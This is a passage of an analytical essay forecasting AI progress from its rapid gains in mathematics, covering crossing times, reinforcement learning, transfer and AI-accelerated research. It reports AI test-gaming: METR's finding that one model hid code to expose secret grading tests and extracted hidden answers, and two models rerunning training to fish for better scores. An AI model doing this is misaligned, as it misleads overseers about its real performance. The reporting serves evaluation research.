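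The estimate of about 30 years hardly changes if hardware contributed less than the correlation suggests. Differences in computing power account for 88% of the variation in chess performance, but software improved over the same years, so the correlation overstates hardware's contribution. Grace estimated in 2013 that hardware produced about half of the progress, which also gives a crossing time of about 30 years.

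In Go, a change of method near the end mattered at least as much. Programs had improved by about one stone (the unit of handicap) a year for three decades, but by September 2015 none had beaten a professional without a handicap. Six months later AlphaGo, which used neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. The "over 30 years" for Go therefore includes a long period of slow progress and a short period of fast progress. Chess had no comparable change of pace. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that progress was almost linear from 1984 to 2018, and that the largest jump was worth only four years of normal progress.

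The ImageNet crossing began with a change of method. The best error rate in the annual contest fell from 26% in 2011 to 15.3% in 2012, when a neural network won for the first time. All three years of the crossing came after that change, so they are more comparable to Go's last two years than to its full thirty. In another field, a few years is a reasonable guess for the crossing if AI already uses the method that will take it to the top of the human range. Otherwise, the wait for a new method could be much longer than the crossing that follows.

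The human range is much wider on some scales than on others. A chess player with the highest human rating, 2882, has an expected score about 160,000 times that of an opponent rated 800. On ImageNet, the trained person made about a quarter as many errors as the median beginner. Millions of people play chess and some devote their lives to it, but nobody competes at labelling photographs, so the best possible human score on ImageNet is unknown. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* treats the trained person's 5.1% error rate as average and requires half that rate for superhuman performance. It dates the start of the crossing to 2013 and the end to 2017.

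### Comparing mathematicians with chess players

In *The Shape of Math To Come*, the number theorist Kontorovich (2025) loosely compared mathematicians' levels to chess ratings, with a new PhD at 2500, an established researcher at 2600, a leading expert at 2700 and the giants of the subject at 2800 or more. Writing in September 2025, Kontorovich placed AI's performance in elite school maths at about 2300 and asked why it shouldn't eventually pass 2800. Moving from school maths to research might only require AI to sustain much longer chains of reasoning without a mistake. At 99% accuracy per step, a 1,000-step argument has about a 0.004% chance of containing no mistakes.

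If AI had improved at mathematics at the pace chess programs improved, it would have needed at least a decade. Chess programs gained about 38 to 50 points a year, depending on the estimate, so they took 10 to 13 years to gain 500 points. Counting from September 2025, that gives a date between 2035 and 2039. Kontorovich similarly treated new research by AI within a decade as an optimistic assumption. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis 14 months later.

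That proof doesn't show that AI has a rating of 2800, however, because a rating is based on every game. A player rated 2300 should score about five points in a hundred games against one rated 2800. The public record in maths consists mostly of successes, because AI companies seldom announce failures.

A single rating also works only if whoever beats strong players reliably beats weaker ones. In maths, AI has settled problems that no mathematician had been able to settle, while doing poorly at work a graduate student could manage. In a chess-style rating, the 300 points between a new PhD and a giant mean that the new PhD would be expected to take 15% of the points in a match. Mathematicians play no such matches, so there are no results from which to calculate the distances between Kontorovich's levels. The analogy ranks mathematicians sensibly, but a forecaster can't use it to calculate how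 long AI will take to move from one level to the next.

### When one model crosses many ranges

The main objection to using the old durations is that engineers built each of those systems for one task. Deep Blue could play only chess. Most recent results in maths come from models that also write software and answer questions about law or biology, and improving the underlying model can raise its performance in all of these fields.

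A reader who commented on Grace's 2015 article explained why this could make the old durations too long. The best chess players are both clever and highly trained, so the distance from beginner to champion may mostly reflect training. Similarly, if a developer took a language model trained on general text and trained it further on British history, its history scores might rise as much as they would from 20 years of progress in general models. The commenter therefore wanted to know how fast AI crosses the human range when the amount of specialised training stays fixed. Progress in maths can't show this, because AI companies trained their models intensively on maths, helped by cheap automatic grading.

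General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* gives the only estimate for general models. It estimates that AI passed the average person in December 2022 and experts in May 2025, and extrapolates the trend to forecast that AI will reach top performers in October 2027. Passing through the human range would then take just under five years, about the same as for maths.

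But the two figures aren't independent. The Lab's scale includes maths benchmarks. Like the index of Ho and colleagues, it also gives each model a single score, so a better model moves up in every field at once.

The same problem will affect any list of recent crossings. Suppose a forecaster adds science exams, programming contests and legal questions to the six cases above, each with a crossing time of five years. The median falls from about 25 years to 5, although the same few models may have produced all three results. Counting those models as a single case keeps the median above 20 years, but most of the other cases are games played by kinds of systems that companies no longer build. Leaving out those games removes that problem but leaves only maths and ImageNet, and two cases are too few to show how much crossing times vary.

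## Why mathematics moved fast, and whether the gains carry over

A forecaster can ask why AI improved so fast at maths and whether the target field has the same advantages, instead of relying on past crossing times. Maths has six advantages. A computer can check the answers, little is lost when an attempt fails, and problems come at every level of difficulty. Nobody has to run an experiment, there is a great deal of written maths to learn from, and AI companies chose to work on it.

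### How a model learns from a maths problem

In reinforcement learning on maths, a model writes several solutions to one problem. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used method, then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

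Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two attempts out of eight are right, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

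Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way. The model made eight attempts at each of about 17,000 problems, and roughly 98,000 of its 138,000 attempts were wrong. It solved about 10,000 of the problems at least once. It learned nothing from the other 7,000, which took up two-fifths of the attempts.

### Answers that a computer can check

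An answer key is the simplest source of rewards. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) also uses two others. For code, a computer runs the program against tests. For answers that can be worded in many ways, a reward model, a second AI trained to judge answers, gives the score. Reward models allow training on essays or conversation, but the model in training learns to exploit their mistakes. Sanderson suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI can tell a B essay from an A essay, but perhaps not an A essay from one that people would want to read.

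Exact checking may matter less than forecasters assume. Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward?*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 5,000 contest problems, once with an answer key and once with a reward model that had no access to the answers. Its score on 500 maths problems rose from 71.6% to 79.8% with the key and to 78.8% without it. *G3PO* (2026) also found the two kinds of reward about equally good on harder contest problems. Yin and colleagues suspect that a good reward model has learned something about what is correct. That probably helps only with solutions the reward model can assess, so these results are weak evidence about research.

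Work that computers can't check has lagged even within maths. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who helped write up the unit distance result, told The Washington Post that the top models overexplain the easy parts of a proof and rush through the hard ones, which a proof checker doesn't penalise. But people's early proofs are often messy too, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow points out in *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Fortnow also finds that Claude writes up proofs better than the unreleased OpenAI model, though Claude may be worse at finding them. Explanation can therefore improve without an automatic check, though not as quickly as proof.

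Rewarding a model for new concepts is even harder. Patel's example on the podcast was group theory, the study of symmetry, which grew out of work by Évariste Galois. The academy rejected Galois's papers. The uses in physics and cryptography that showed the idea's value took about a century to arrive, which is too long for any company to wait for feedback when training a model.

### Cheap failures and a supply of problems

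Patel thinks people overstate how much easy checking explains AI's progress in mathematics. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, yet AI has improved slowly at using websites. A shop will block a model that tries the same checkout a thousand times, and building a copy of every website takes a lot of labour. A model can retry a maths problem freely, and the problem stays the same, so any difference in the result must come from what the model did. Markets and businesses change daily, so a model that makes more money on Tuesday than on Monday may not have traded any better. Patel calls this an outsider's theory, but it fits the GRPO formula, which attributes every difference within a group of attempts to the model.

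Being able to fail without doing much harm also helps after training. OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026). Brown, who works on such systems at OpenAI, explained that models do better the longer they think, but nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Running many agents at once is less efficient, but faster. In the large release of proofs in October, OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it was given, according to Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026) in Computational Complexity. Its failures only used up computing time, whereas in medicine or law they would have harmed patients or clients.

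Because a model learns only from problems it sometimes solves, it needs harder ones as it improves. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose the training problems for *When Domains Interact* by how difficult they were for another model. School exams and contests supply problems at every level up to the Olympiad. Above that, companies need new ones, and Patel guesses that they make some by removing assumptions from existing problems. Sanderson imagines a program that spends ten years extending Mathlib, the main library of maths written in Lean, without anyone checking on it. In most other fields, an invented problem also needs a simulated patient or customer, and the model learns any errors in the simulation.

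A maths problem also contains everything a model needs to solve it, so training can run as fast as the computers allow. In experimental science, training has to wait for the results of experiments.

### Reading matter and deliberate effort

Before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict written text. Reinforcement learning can then reward a good solution only if the model sometimes writes one. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) tested this on a model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. After training on general text, reinforcement learning alone left the model well behind a version that had first imitated worked solutions. Adding 10 billion tokens of maths to the training text closed much of the gap.

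Yang and colleagues found a more surprising sign of the same effect when they trained Qwen3-4B on science, logic or puzzles. Its maths score rose by 18 to 24 points, nearly as much as the 26 points it gained from training on maths. They suspect that the model's initial training text contained so much maths that almost any practice in reasoning helped it use what it had learned. Some of the rapid progress in maths may therefore come from skills that models had already learned from text.

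Deliberate effort matters at every stage, because someone has to collect the problems, write the graders and pay for the failed attempts. Hilton thinks AI companies chose maths partly for the publicity and research discoveries, and partly because it was tractable. The effort was therefore partly a result of maths' other advantages. Effort is also the easiest advantage to reproduce elsewhere, since a company can move staff to another field within months but can't make a clinical trial cheap to repeat.

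### Hilton's forecast of a gap

In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025), Hilton used several of these causes to argue that superhuman maths AI could arrive years before AI automates much other work. Hilton considered vastly superhuman maths AI a serious possibility within 4 to 8 years (2029 to 2033), and thought a lag of 2 to 5 years or more before broad automation was quite plausible.

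Hilton defines an AI as "vastly superhuman" at maths if it can return, within a couple of hours, a formal proof or disproof for any problem that a human mathematician could have solved informally in about ten years.

The argument for maths starts from board games and video games, where automatic scoring let a fairly small research effort produce superhuman AI. Maths can be scored in a similar way. But problems with known human answers can't take a model far beyond people, so Hilton thought that going further would also require a way to generate varied problems in small steps of difficulty, and reliable translation of ordinary maths into formal language so that models couldn't fool the grader. Hilton thought the models of 2025 were close to managing both.

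The argument for a lag is that AI had improved more slowly at work that is hard to check, such as running a small business. Such work would still benefit from larger models and transfer. Where that proved too slow, companies would have to collect expensive feedback over long periods, and building the infrastructure might take years. Hilton also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, which was about 0.01% of world GDP. OpenAI projected tenfold growth in four years, and another tenfold rise in the next four would bring AI revenue to only about 1% of world GDP by 2033.

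One commenter disputed the need for formal translation, guessing that the 2025 Olympiad golds came from models that had learned to check informal proofs. If so, the same skill might work in other fields where checking is fairly easy, such as software, and those fields wouldn't lag far behind mathematics. Hilton agreed about the Olympiad but thought known answers had probably still been important in training, and those run out once AI passes human level.

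In another reply, a commenter thought Hilton's conclusion depended heavily on his deliberate choice to leave out any speedup from AI improving AI. Fully automating research engineering might make AI progress three times as fast, which would shorten the lag. The commenter still found the conclusion plausible, and Hilton conceded that AI research "might be a different story".

By December 2026 AI was well ahead of Hilton's schedule in maths, though it had not clearly passed the test. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for far longer than ten years, so AI has solved harder problems than the test requires. It has not shown the required speed or reliability. The Navier–Stokes proof took days, and the Riemann proof took weeks with a mathematician's help. The 90% failure rate in October is harder to interpret, because some of those problems may be too hard for any mathematician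 to solve in ten years, and passing the test doesn't require solving those. A fair trial would use a large sample of problems that people had recently solved after years of work. The first round of First Proof was similar, but it had only ten questions.

Events have partly supported both sides of the debate over formal proof. Patel pointed out that the published reasoning behind the unit distance result contained no Lean, so informal methods can produce results on important open problems. But they also let errors through. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that OpenAI withdrew three unformalised manuscripts after someone found a sign error. Meanwhile, translating proofs into Lean has become much easier. In the Computational Complexity post *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow explains that some results about computation are hard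 to formalise because Lean requires long proofs of steps that any reader would find obvious. By the time the post appeared, OpenAI had formalised the result that prompted it, and Fortnow added that readers could perhaps ignore the whole post.

It is too early to test the lag Hilton suggested. AI is weak at long computer tasks, as Hilton expected, but if vastly superhuman maths is arriving now, even the shortest lag Hilton suggested would last until late 2028.

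### What training on maths does to other skills

The lag would be shorter if practice at maths also made models better at other work. Researchers have checked this by training a model only on maths and then testing it on other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first looked at more than 20 open models that were good at maths and found that, for most of them, the gains had not carried over to other fields.

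They then trained one version of Qwen3-14B on maths by reinforcement learning and another by having it imitate correct solutions from a stronger model. Both versions went from 13% to over 50% on the 2024 AIME and improved by similar amounts on science questions. But the imitating version fell from 30% to 22% on coding and from 69% to 42% on following instructions. The version trained by reinforcement learning avoided these losses. The table compares its results with those of three later experiments that also used reinforcement learning on maths alone.

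| Experiment | Model | Clear gains outside maths | Little or no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | Coding 30% to 41%, science 43% to 58% | Following instructions 69% to 70% |
| Hou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Average of 12 tests 34% to 44% | Ground Cocoa, a reasoning test, unchanged at 35% |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Coding 59% to 83%, conversation 27% to 64% | Science unchanged at 43% |
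| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Science 11% to 20%, logic 21% to 30% | Puzzles 2% to 6% |

Some of these gains are probably smaller than they look. On MMLU-Pro, one of the 12 tests that Hou and colleagues used, the untrained model got 9%, about what guessing among the ten options would give, and the trained one got 46%. A model could gain a lot on such a test just by learning to present its answers in the expected form. The two experiments on Qwen3-4B also gave different results for science. Yang and colleagues measured a gain of 9 points, but even their trained model scored below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Yin and colleagues measured a much higher starting score and found no gain.

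The coding gain looks more solid, but it may have little to do with maths. When Yin and colleagues instead trained the same model on ordinary conversation, with a reward model as the judge, its coding improved by almost the same amount. It also matched the maths-trained model on most maths tests and did better in conversation, scoring 79% against 64%, though another AI judged the conversations and the judge's biases may explain part of that gap. Both kinds of training probably brought out reasoning ability that the model already had.

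Direct practice usually worked far better than transfer. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, maths training raised the logic score by 9 points, while logic training raised it by 77 points, to 98%. Maths training could also do harm when it came after science training, cutting one model's science score from 38% to 25%. When the maths training came before the science training, the science score reached 41%.

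Whether gains carry over also depends on the training method. Hou and colleagues found that gains from imitation carried over as well as those from reinforcement learning when the imitating model saw as many solutions as the reinforcement learning model, including wrong ones. Too little variety in the examples may therefore explain the losses that Huan and colleagues found. Training on maths doesn't easily repair such losses, though. *TUDUM* (2026) reports that teaching a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, to reason in Turkish cut its score for following instructions from 89% to 73%, and reinforcement learning on maths raised it only to 76%. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) reports better results for models that pass their calculations through the same layers several times. Rewarding the intermediate stages of that process, on maths problems only, improved other skills more than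 GRPO did.

All these models are small, and most of the experiments used only a few thousand problems. AI companies train far larger models on many subjects at once, so transfer in those models could be greater. Research-level maths may transfer less because, according to Hilton, it depends more and more on intuitions specific to one subject.

### The nearest fields

Theoretical computer science has nearly all the advantages of maths, so it should have progressed at about the same time, and it did. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Fortnow wrote that, if the proofs held up, the field had made more progress in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

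Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every choice takes 2^n steps. According to the hypothesis, there is a fixed c > 0 such that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn). Fortnow gives the main part of the new algorithm's running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) as:

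2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent eventually drops below cn for every fixed c, but extremely slowly. If we ignore the constant hidden in the O and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent equals n at 65,536 variables and falls to n/2 only at 2^256 variables, a 78-digit number. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's details that it tries every possibility on any input that fits in a computer. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the programs people already use. The refutation also removes the support for many results about how hard other problems are, though those results may still be true.

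The matrix multiplication result is similar. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the school method takes about n^3 steps, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024. OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October and proved in November that no method can do better, although many researchers had expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. Doubling the size of the tables multiplies the work by 8 with the school method, by about 5.2 with the best method of 2024 and by about 4.8 with the new one. Three groups have re-proved or extended the October result, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it. Maier expects no effect on practical computing, because the exponent describes only how the work grows for very large tables.

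Cryptography is a better test of practical results. Attacks are easy to check, since a forged signature either passes or doesn't. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that experts had reviewed for two years. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the model worked largely alone for about 60 hours. It cut the work needed to break the smallest test version from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, and the designers withdrew the scheme. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures and recover keys with less computation in 1024-bit RSA, an old version of a common system. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) notes that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

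A forecaster could easily have underestimated AI's progress in cryptography. In October, Birch noticed that it was missing from OpenAI's long list of results and concluded that AI had made some progress, but not yet where it mattered most. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat to the public, according to KBY Technologies' *OpenAI and Anthropic Cryptography Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (2026) reports that unpublished findings at both companies had already prompted a warning from the US National Security Agency. Companies have good reasons to keep such discoveries quiet, so a field can look further behind than it is.

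Progress in these fields confirms that AI can move quickly where conditions resemble those in maths, but the fields are too close to maths to be much use for forecasting progress in biology or office work. AI's progress in them also has limits. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly, is still open. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises against expecting AI to settle it soon.

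### Five target fields compared with maths

The scores below are rough judgements of how far each field shares the advantages of maths.

| Cause | Theoretical computer science | Software engineering | AI research | Laboratory biology | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Cheap failures | High | High | Medium | Low | Low |
| Problems at graded difficulty | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
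| No outside experiments | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Written material | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Effort by AI companies | High | High | High | Medium | High |

Software gets only a medium score for checking because a program can pass every test and still be badly designed. AI research scores in the middle because its results are often checkable, as Patel argues, but large experiments are expensive. Much of the written material for office work is in private files.

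Adding up the scores in a column would be misleading, because one missing advantage can hold back a field that has the others. For example, online shopping is easy to check, but models can't practise it freely. A forecaster should look first at the lowest scores and ask whether money can raise them. Companies can pay experts to write graded office tasks and build copies of office software where mistakes do no harm. But a simulated biology lab would have to predict what living cells do, which is often what the experiment is meant to find out.

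## Predicting AI research from mathematics

AI's progress in mathematics matters most to forecasters for what it suggests about AI research, because faster AI research would speed up AI's progress in every other field. Dwarkesh Patel has made the fullest case for forecasting AI research from mathematics. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, after three months of debating the question and watching AI's progress on verifiable tasks, Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible.

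### From conjectures to training recipes

Patel starts with how quickly AI has progressed in maths, from unreliable four-digit sums in 2023 to Olympiad gold in 2025, then Erdős problems and a Millennium problem in 2026. Patel says that in 2024 models could barely solve any problem from a high-school contest. This makes progress look faster than it was, because by September 2024 o1 was solving most of the AIME and Google DeepMind's systems had won Olympiad silver.

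AI has done best at well-defined problems, such as finding counterexamples, and Ord doubts that it can yet ask important questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters much less in AI research than in maths. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing group theory was worth more than settling any one conjecture. AI companies want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and they will use ones that work even if nobody can explain them. According to Patel, the last 15 years of progress in neural networks needed little new theory. The AI research equivalent of working through random conjectures would be enormously valuable, even though doing this in mathematics would achieve little.

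Patel's example is the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Patel's friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers already knew about attention, a mechanism that lets a model draw directly on distant parts of a text. They had seen that it could carry information across long sequences and let computers do more of the training in parallel. If Douglas is right, researchers lacked the persistence to combine known ideas, and AI has shown plenty of that persistence in maths.

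The example relies on hindsight. In 2015 researchers had many ideas they could have combined, and they couldn't know that this combination would matter most. An AI that tried them all would have needed the resources to run every failed experiment as well as the successful one.

For AI to grind through training recipes, it needs a score for each one. The main score is the loss on held-out text, which measures how well a model predicts writing that its developers kept out of its training:

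loss = −(1/N) × Σ log2 p(token)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 2 bits means the model typically gave the right token a probability of 25%, and a loss of 1.9 bits means about 27%. A computer can calculate the loss without anyone judging the model's writing.

Patel suggests other measures that don't depend on how the model works: how fast it masters a video game it has never seen, how many open maths problems it can solve, and how quickly a model trained on nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

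Finally, Patel predicts how better AI research would improve AI in general. Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and then to progress as much in one year as it did in the about six years from GPT-3 to GPT-6. Patel still considers GPT-6 "narrow" because it can solve Millennium problems but can't do a video editor's job. It does almost everything far better than GPT-3, though, and Patel thinks one more improvement of that size would produce models that are general in the way people are.

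### Choosing a metric, gaming it and finding the data

Replying on X to the essay, Cindy Wu objected that most of the work is turning a vague goal into something a computer can score. Once researchers have a metric that captures the goal and that models can't game, she argued, raising the score is easier. Patel replied that such metrics already exist, and that discoveries about learning tend to be general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it proved just as useful for predicting text and generating images. They first developed reasoning models on school maths and simple coding, and the methods they used later helped in many other fields.

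These examples support the claim that a good learning method spreads. They are weaker evidence that Patel's metrics track general ability, because AI has already done very well on versions of two of them. The best score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 went from almost zero to almost perfect within months, and AI has solved hundreds of open maths problems. Yet the same generation of models still can't edit Patel's videos. Commercial games may be a better test than the small ones in ARC-AGI-3, but a company that had picked these two metrics a year ago would now have near-perfect scores and a model that still couldn't do most jobs.

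The loss on held-out text is harder to exhaust, but it mainly guides pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of the recent progress in maths came from reinforcement learning, where developers have to choose tasks and graders, so Wu's objection applies more strongly there.

Models can also game the tests used to measure them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested it on software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to expose the secret tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

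Patel's point about generality partly addresses this, because a real advance should show up on many tests, while a trick that beats one test seldom works on unrelated ones. But checking every result on many tests takes time and chips. A proof checker leaves far less room for cheating, which is one reason companies could let models work through maths problems with so little supervision.

Wu also argued that progress depends on data, which somebody has to collect or design. Patel agreed that data matters and paid for a study to measure how much. Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. The computing cost tens of thousands of dollars, possibly as much as $100,000. Han found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better model designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering text more carefully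 and generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do both without expertise in any other subject, so Patel concludes that an AI able to do their work could improve the data too.

That is a good answer for pre-training but less convincing for skills that models still lack, because filtering web text won't show a model how an experienced video editor decides what to cut. To teach those skills, companies need recordings, expert graders or practice on real jobs, and an AI researcher inside a data centre can't produce any of these just by thinking faster.

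### Experiments need computing power

A proof needs only the computers that run the model. A new training recipe also needs trial runs, on chips that the company could use for something else. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt to relate the two inputs:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

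Software progress means better ways of building models, rather than bigger training runs. Labour includes work by people and AI, and R&D compute is the computing power used for experiments. If R&D compute stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes software progress only about 3.5 times as fast. The table gives the labour needed for several speedups.

| Software progress | Labour needed if R&D compute stays fixed | Labour needed if R&D compute grows by the same factor |
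|---|---|---|
| 2 times as fast | 3.5 times | 2 times |
| 3 times as fast | 7.4 times | 3 times |
| 6 times as fast | 26 times | 6 times |
| 10 times as fast | 66 times | 10 times |

Patel's forecast of six years' progress in one year corresponds roughly to the third row. Even 26 times the labour might not be enough, because much of the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-6 came from larger training runs, which faster research doesn't provide. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. But AI labour is much easier to multiply than human labour, and a 26-fold increase is not absurd for a company that can run thousands of copies of a model.

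Nobody knows the exponents well. If both are 0.5, a sixfold speedup needs 36 times the labour rather than 26 times. The equation also assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments, but there must be a limit to this.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the argument mainly for this reason. People who expect an intelligence explosion usually think AI could become many orders of magnitude more efficient at using a fixed supply of chips and a roughly fixed supply of real-world data, with each improvement speeding up the next. In the debate Patel hosted, Erdil gave this a 10% to 20% chance of happening within three years, because there isn't enough evidence for a higher estimate. Maths can't supply that evidence, because solving its problems never required AI companies to divide scarce chips among thousands of trial training runs.

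### AI's effect on research at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. They measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

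Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably contributed to the speedup in late 2025.

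Both numbers are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate of 1.9 ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would mean part of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

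The 80% figure is much harder to check than the benchmark trend. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers, and METR acknowledges that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust.

The case would be weaker if it relied on public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says they could be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump, at Claude Mythos. The internal models make that reading hard to defend. As in maths, a forecaster who sees only public releases may notice a change months late.

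Researchers' use of AI has also grown quickly. Patel reports that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use used about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer and over $7,000 a day by the end of August. Anthropic said Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how much work the companies give to AI, but not how much that work improves the next model.

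Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculated how much faster individual researchers must be working. Suppose that better methods and larger training runs each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while training runs grow at the old pace, better methods must contribute three. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) allows for methods improving two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must have increased by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times.

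Cotra raises the figure to about ten because researchers have also been using up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speedup at about twelve times. It is encouraging that the two estimates are close, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and Cotra's figure depends on METR's estimate and on the assumption that experiment compute didn't grow unusually fast.

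Tadepalli disputes that assumption. A company whose researchers can test ten times as many ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips. If it did, some of the acceleration would be due to the chips, and AI's share would fall below half. As a rough calculation, if labour and R&D compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain in software progress, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but experiments use chips separately from training, so more compute for experiments may still explain part of it.

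The source of the acceleration matters more for a forecast than its present size. AI labour can keep growing as models improve. A company can quickly move chips from other work to experiments, but once it has no more to move, it has to wait for new data centres. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

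The assessment supports one part of Patel's argument, that AI can speed up research with measurable goals. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which are also the kind AI has done best on in maths. It is still unknown whether the resulting models are also improving twice as fast at work without a clear standard of success.

### Can AI do a research project alone?

A team of people and AI can be much faster than people alone, even if AI could never finish a project by itself. A taxonomy from Epoch AI divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. One weak step can spoil a project in which AI does everything else well, so tests of whole projects are a useful check on predictions based on maths.

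The test closest to Patel's idea of grinding is Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026) describe in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a new post-training method, a way to improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Each model had 3,000 hours of time on GPUs, the chips used to train AI. The researchers compared the results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

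On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. This fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for the method slowing training and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Even that 15% seemed to come from existing methods the model knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs, although both had noted that luck would raise the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", where a checkpoint is a saved version of the model. If a useless method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true level. This is a concrete example of Wu's objection about gaming, that a company cannot trust a result just because a computer can calculate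 it.

Newer models had probably read about SDPO during training, so they didn't have to invent it. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly reimplementing it, and Fable 5.1 tried it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither matched the original. Owen and Bye conclude that AI still has trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out, though they say the latest models do far better than models would have a year earlier.

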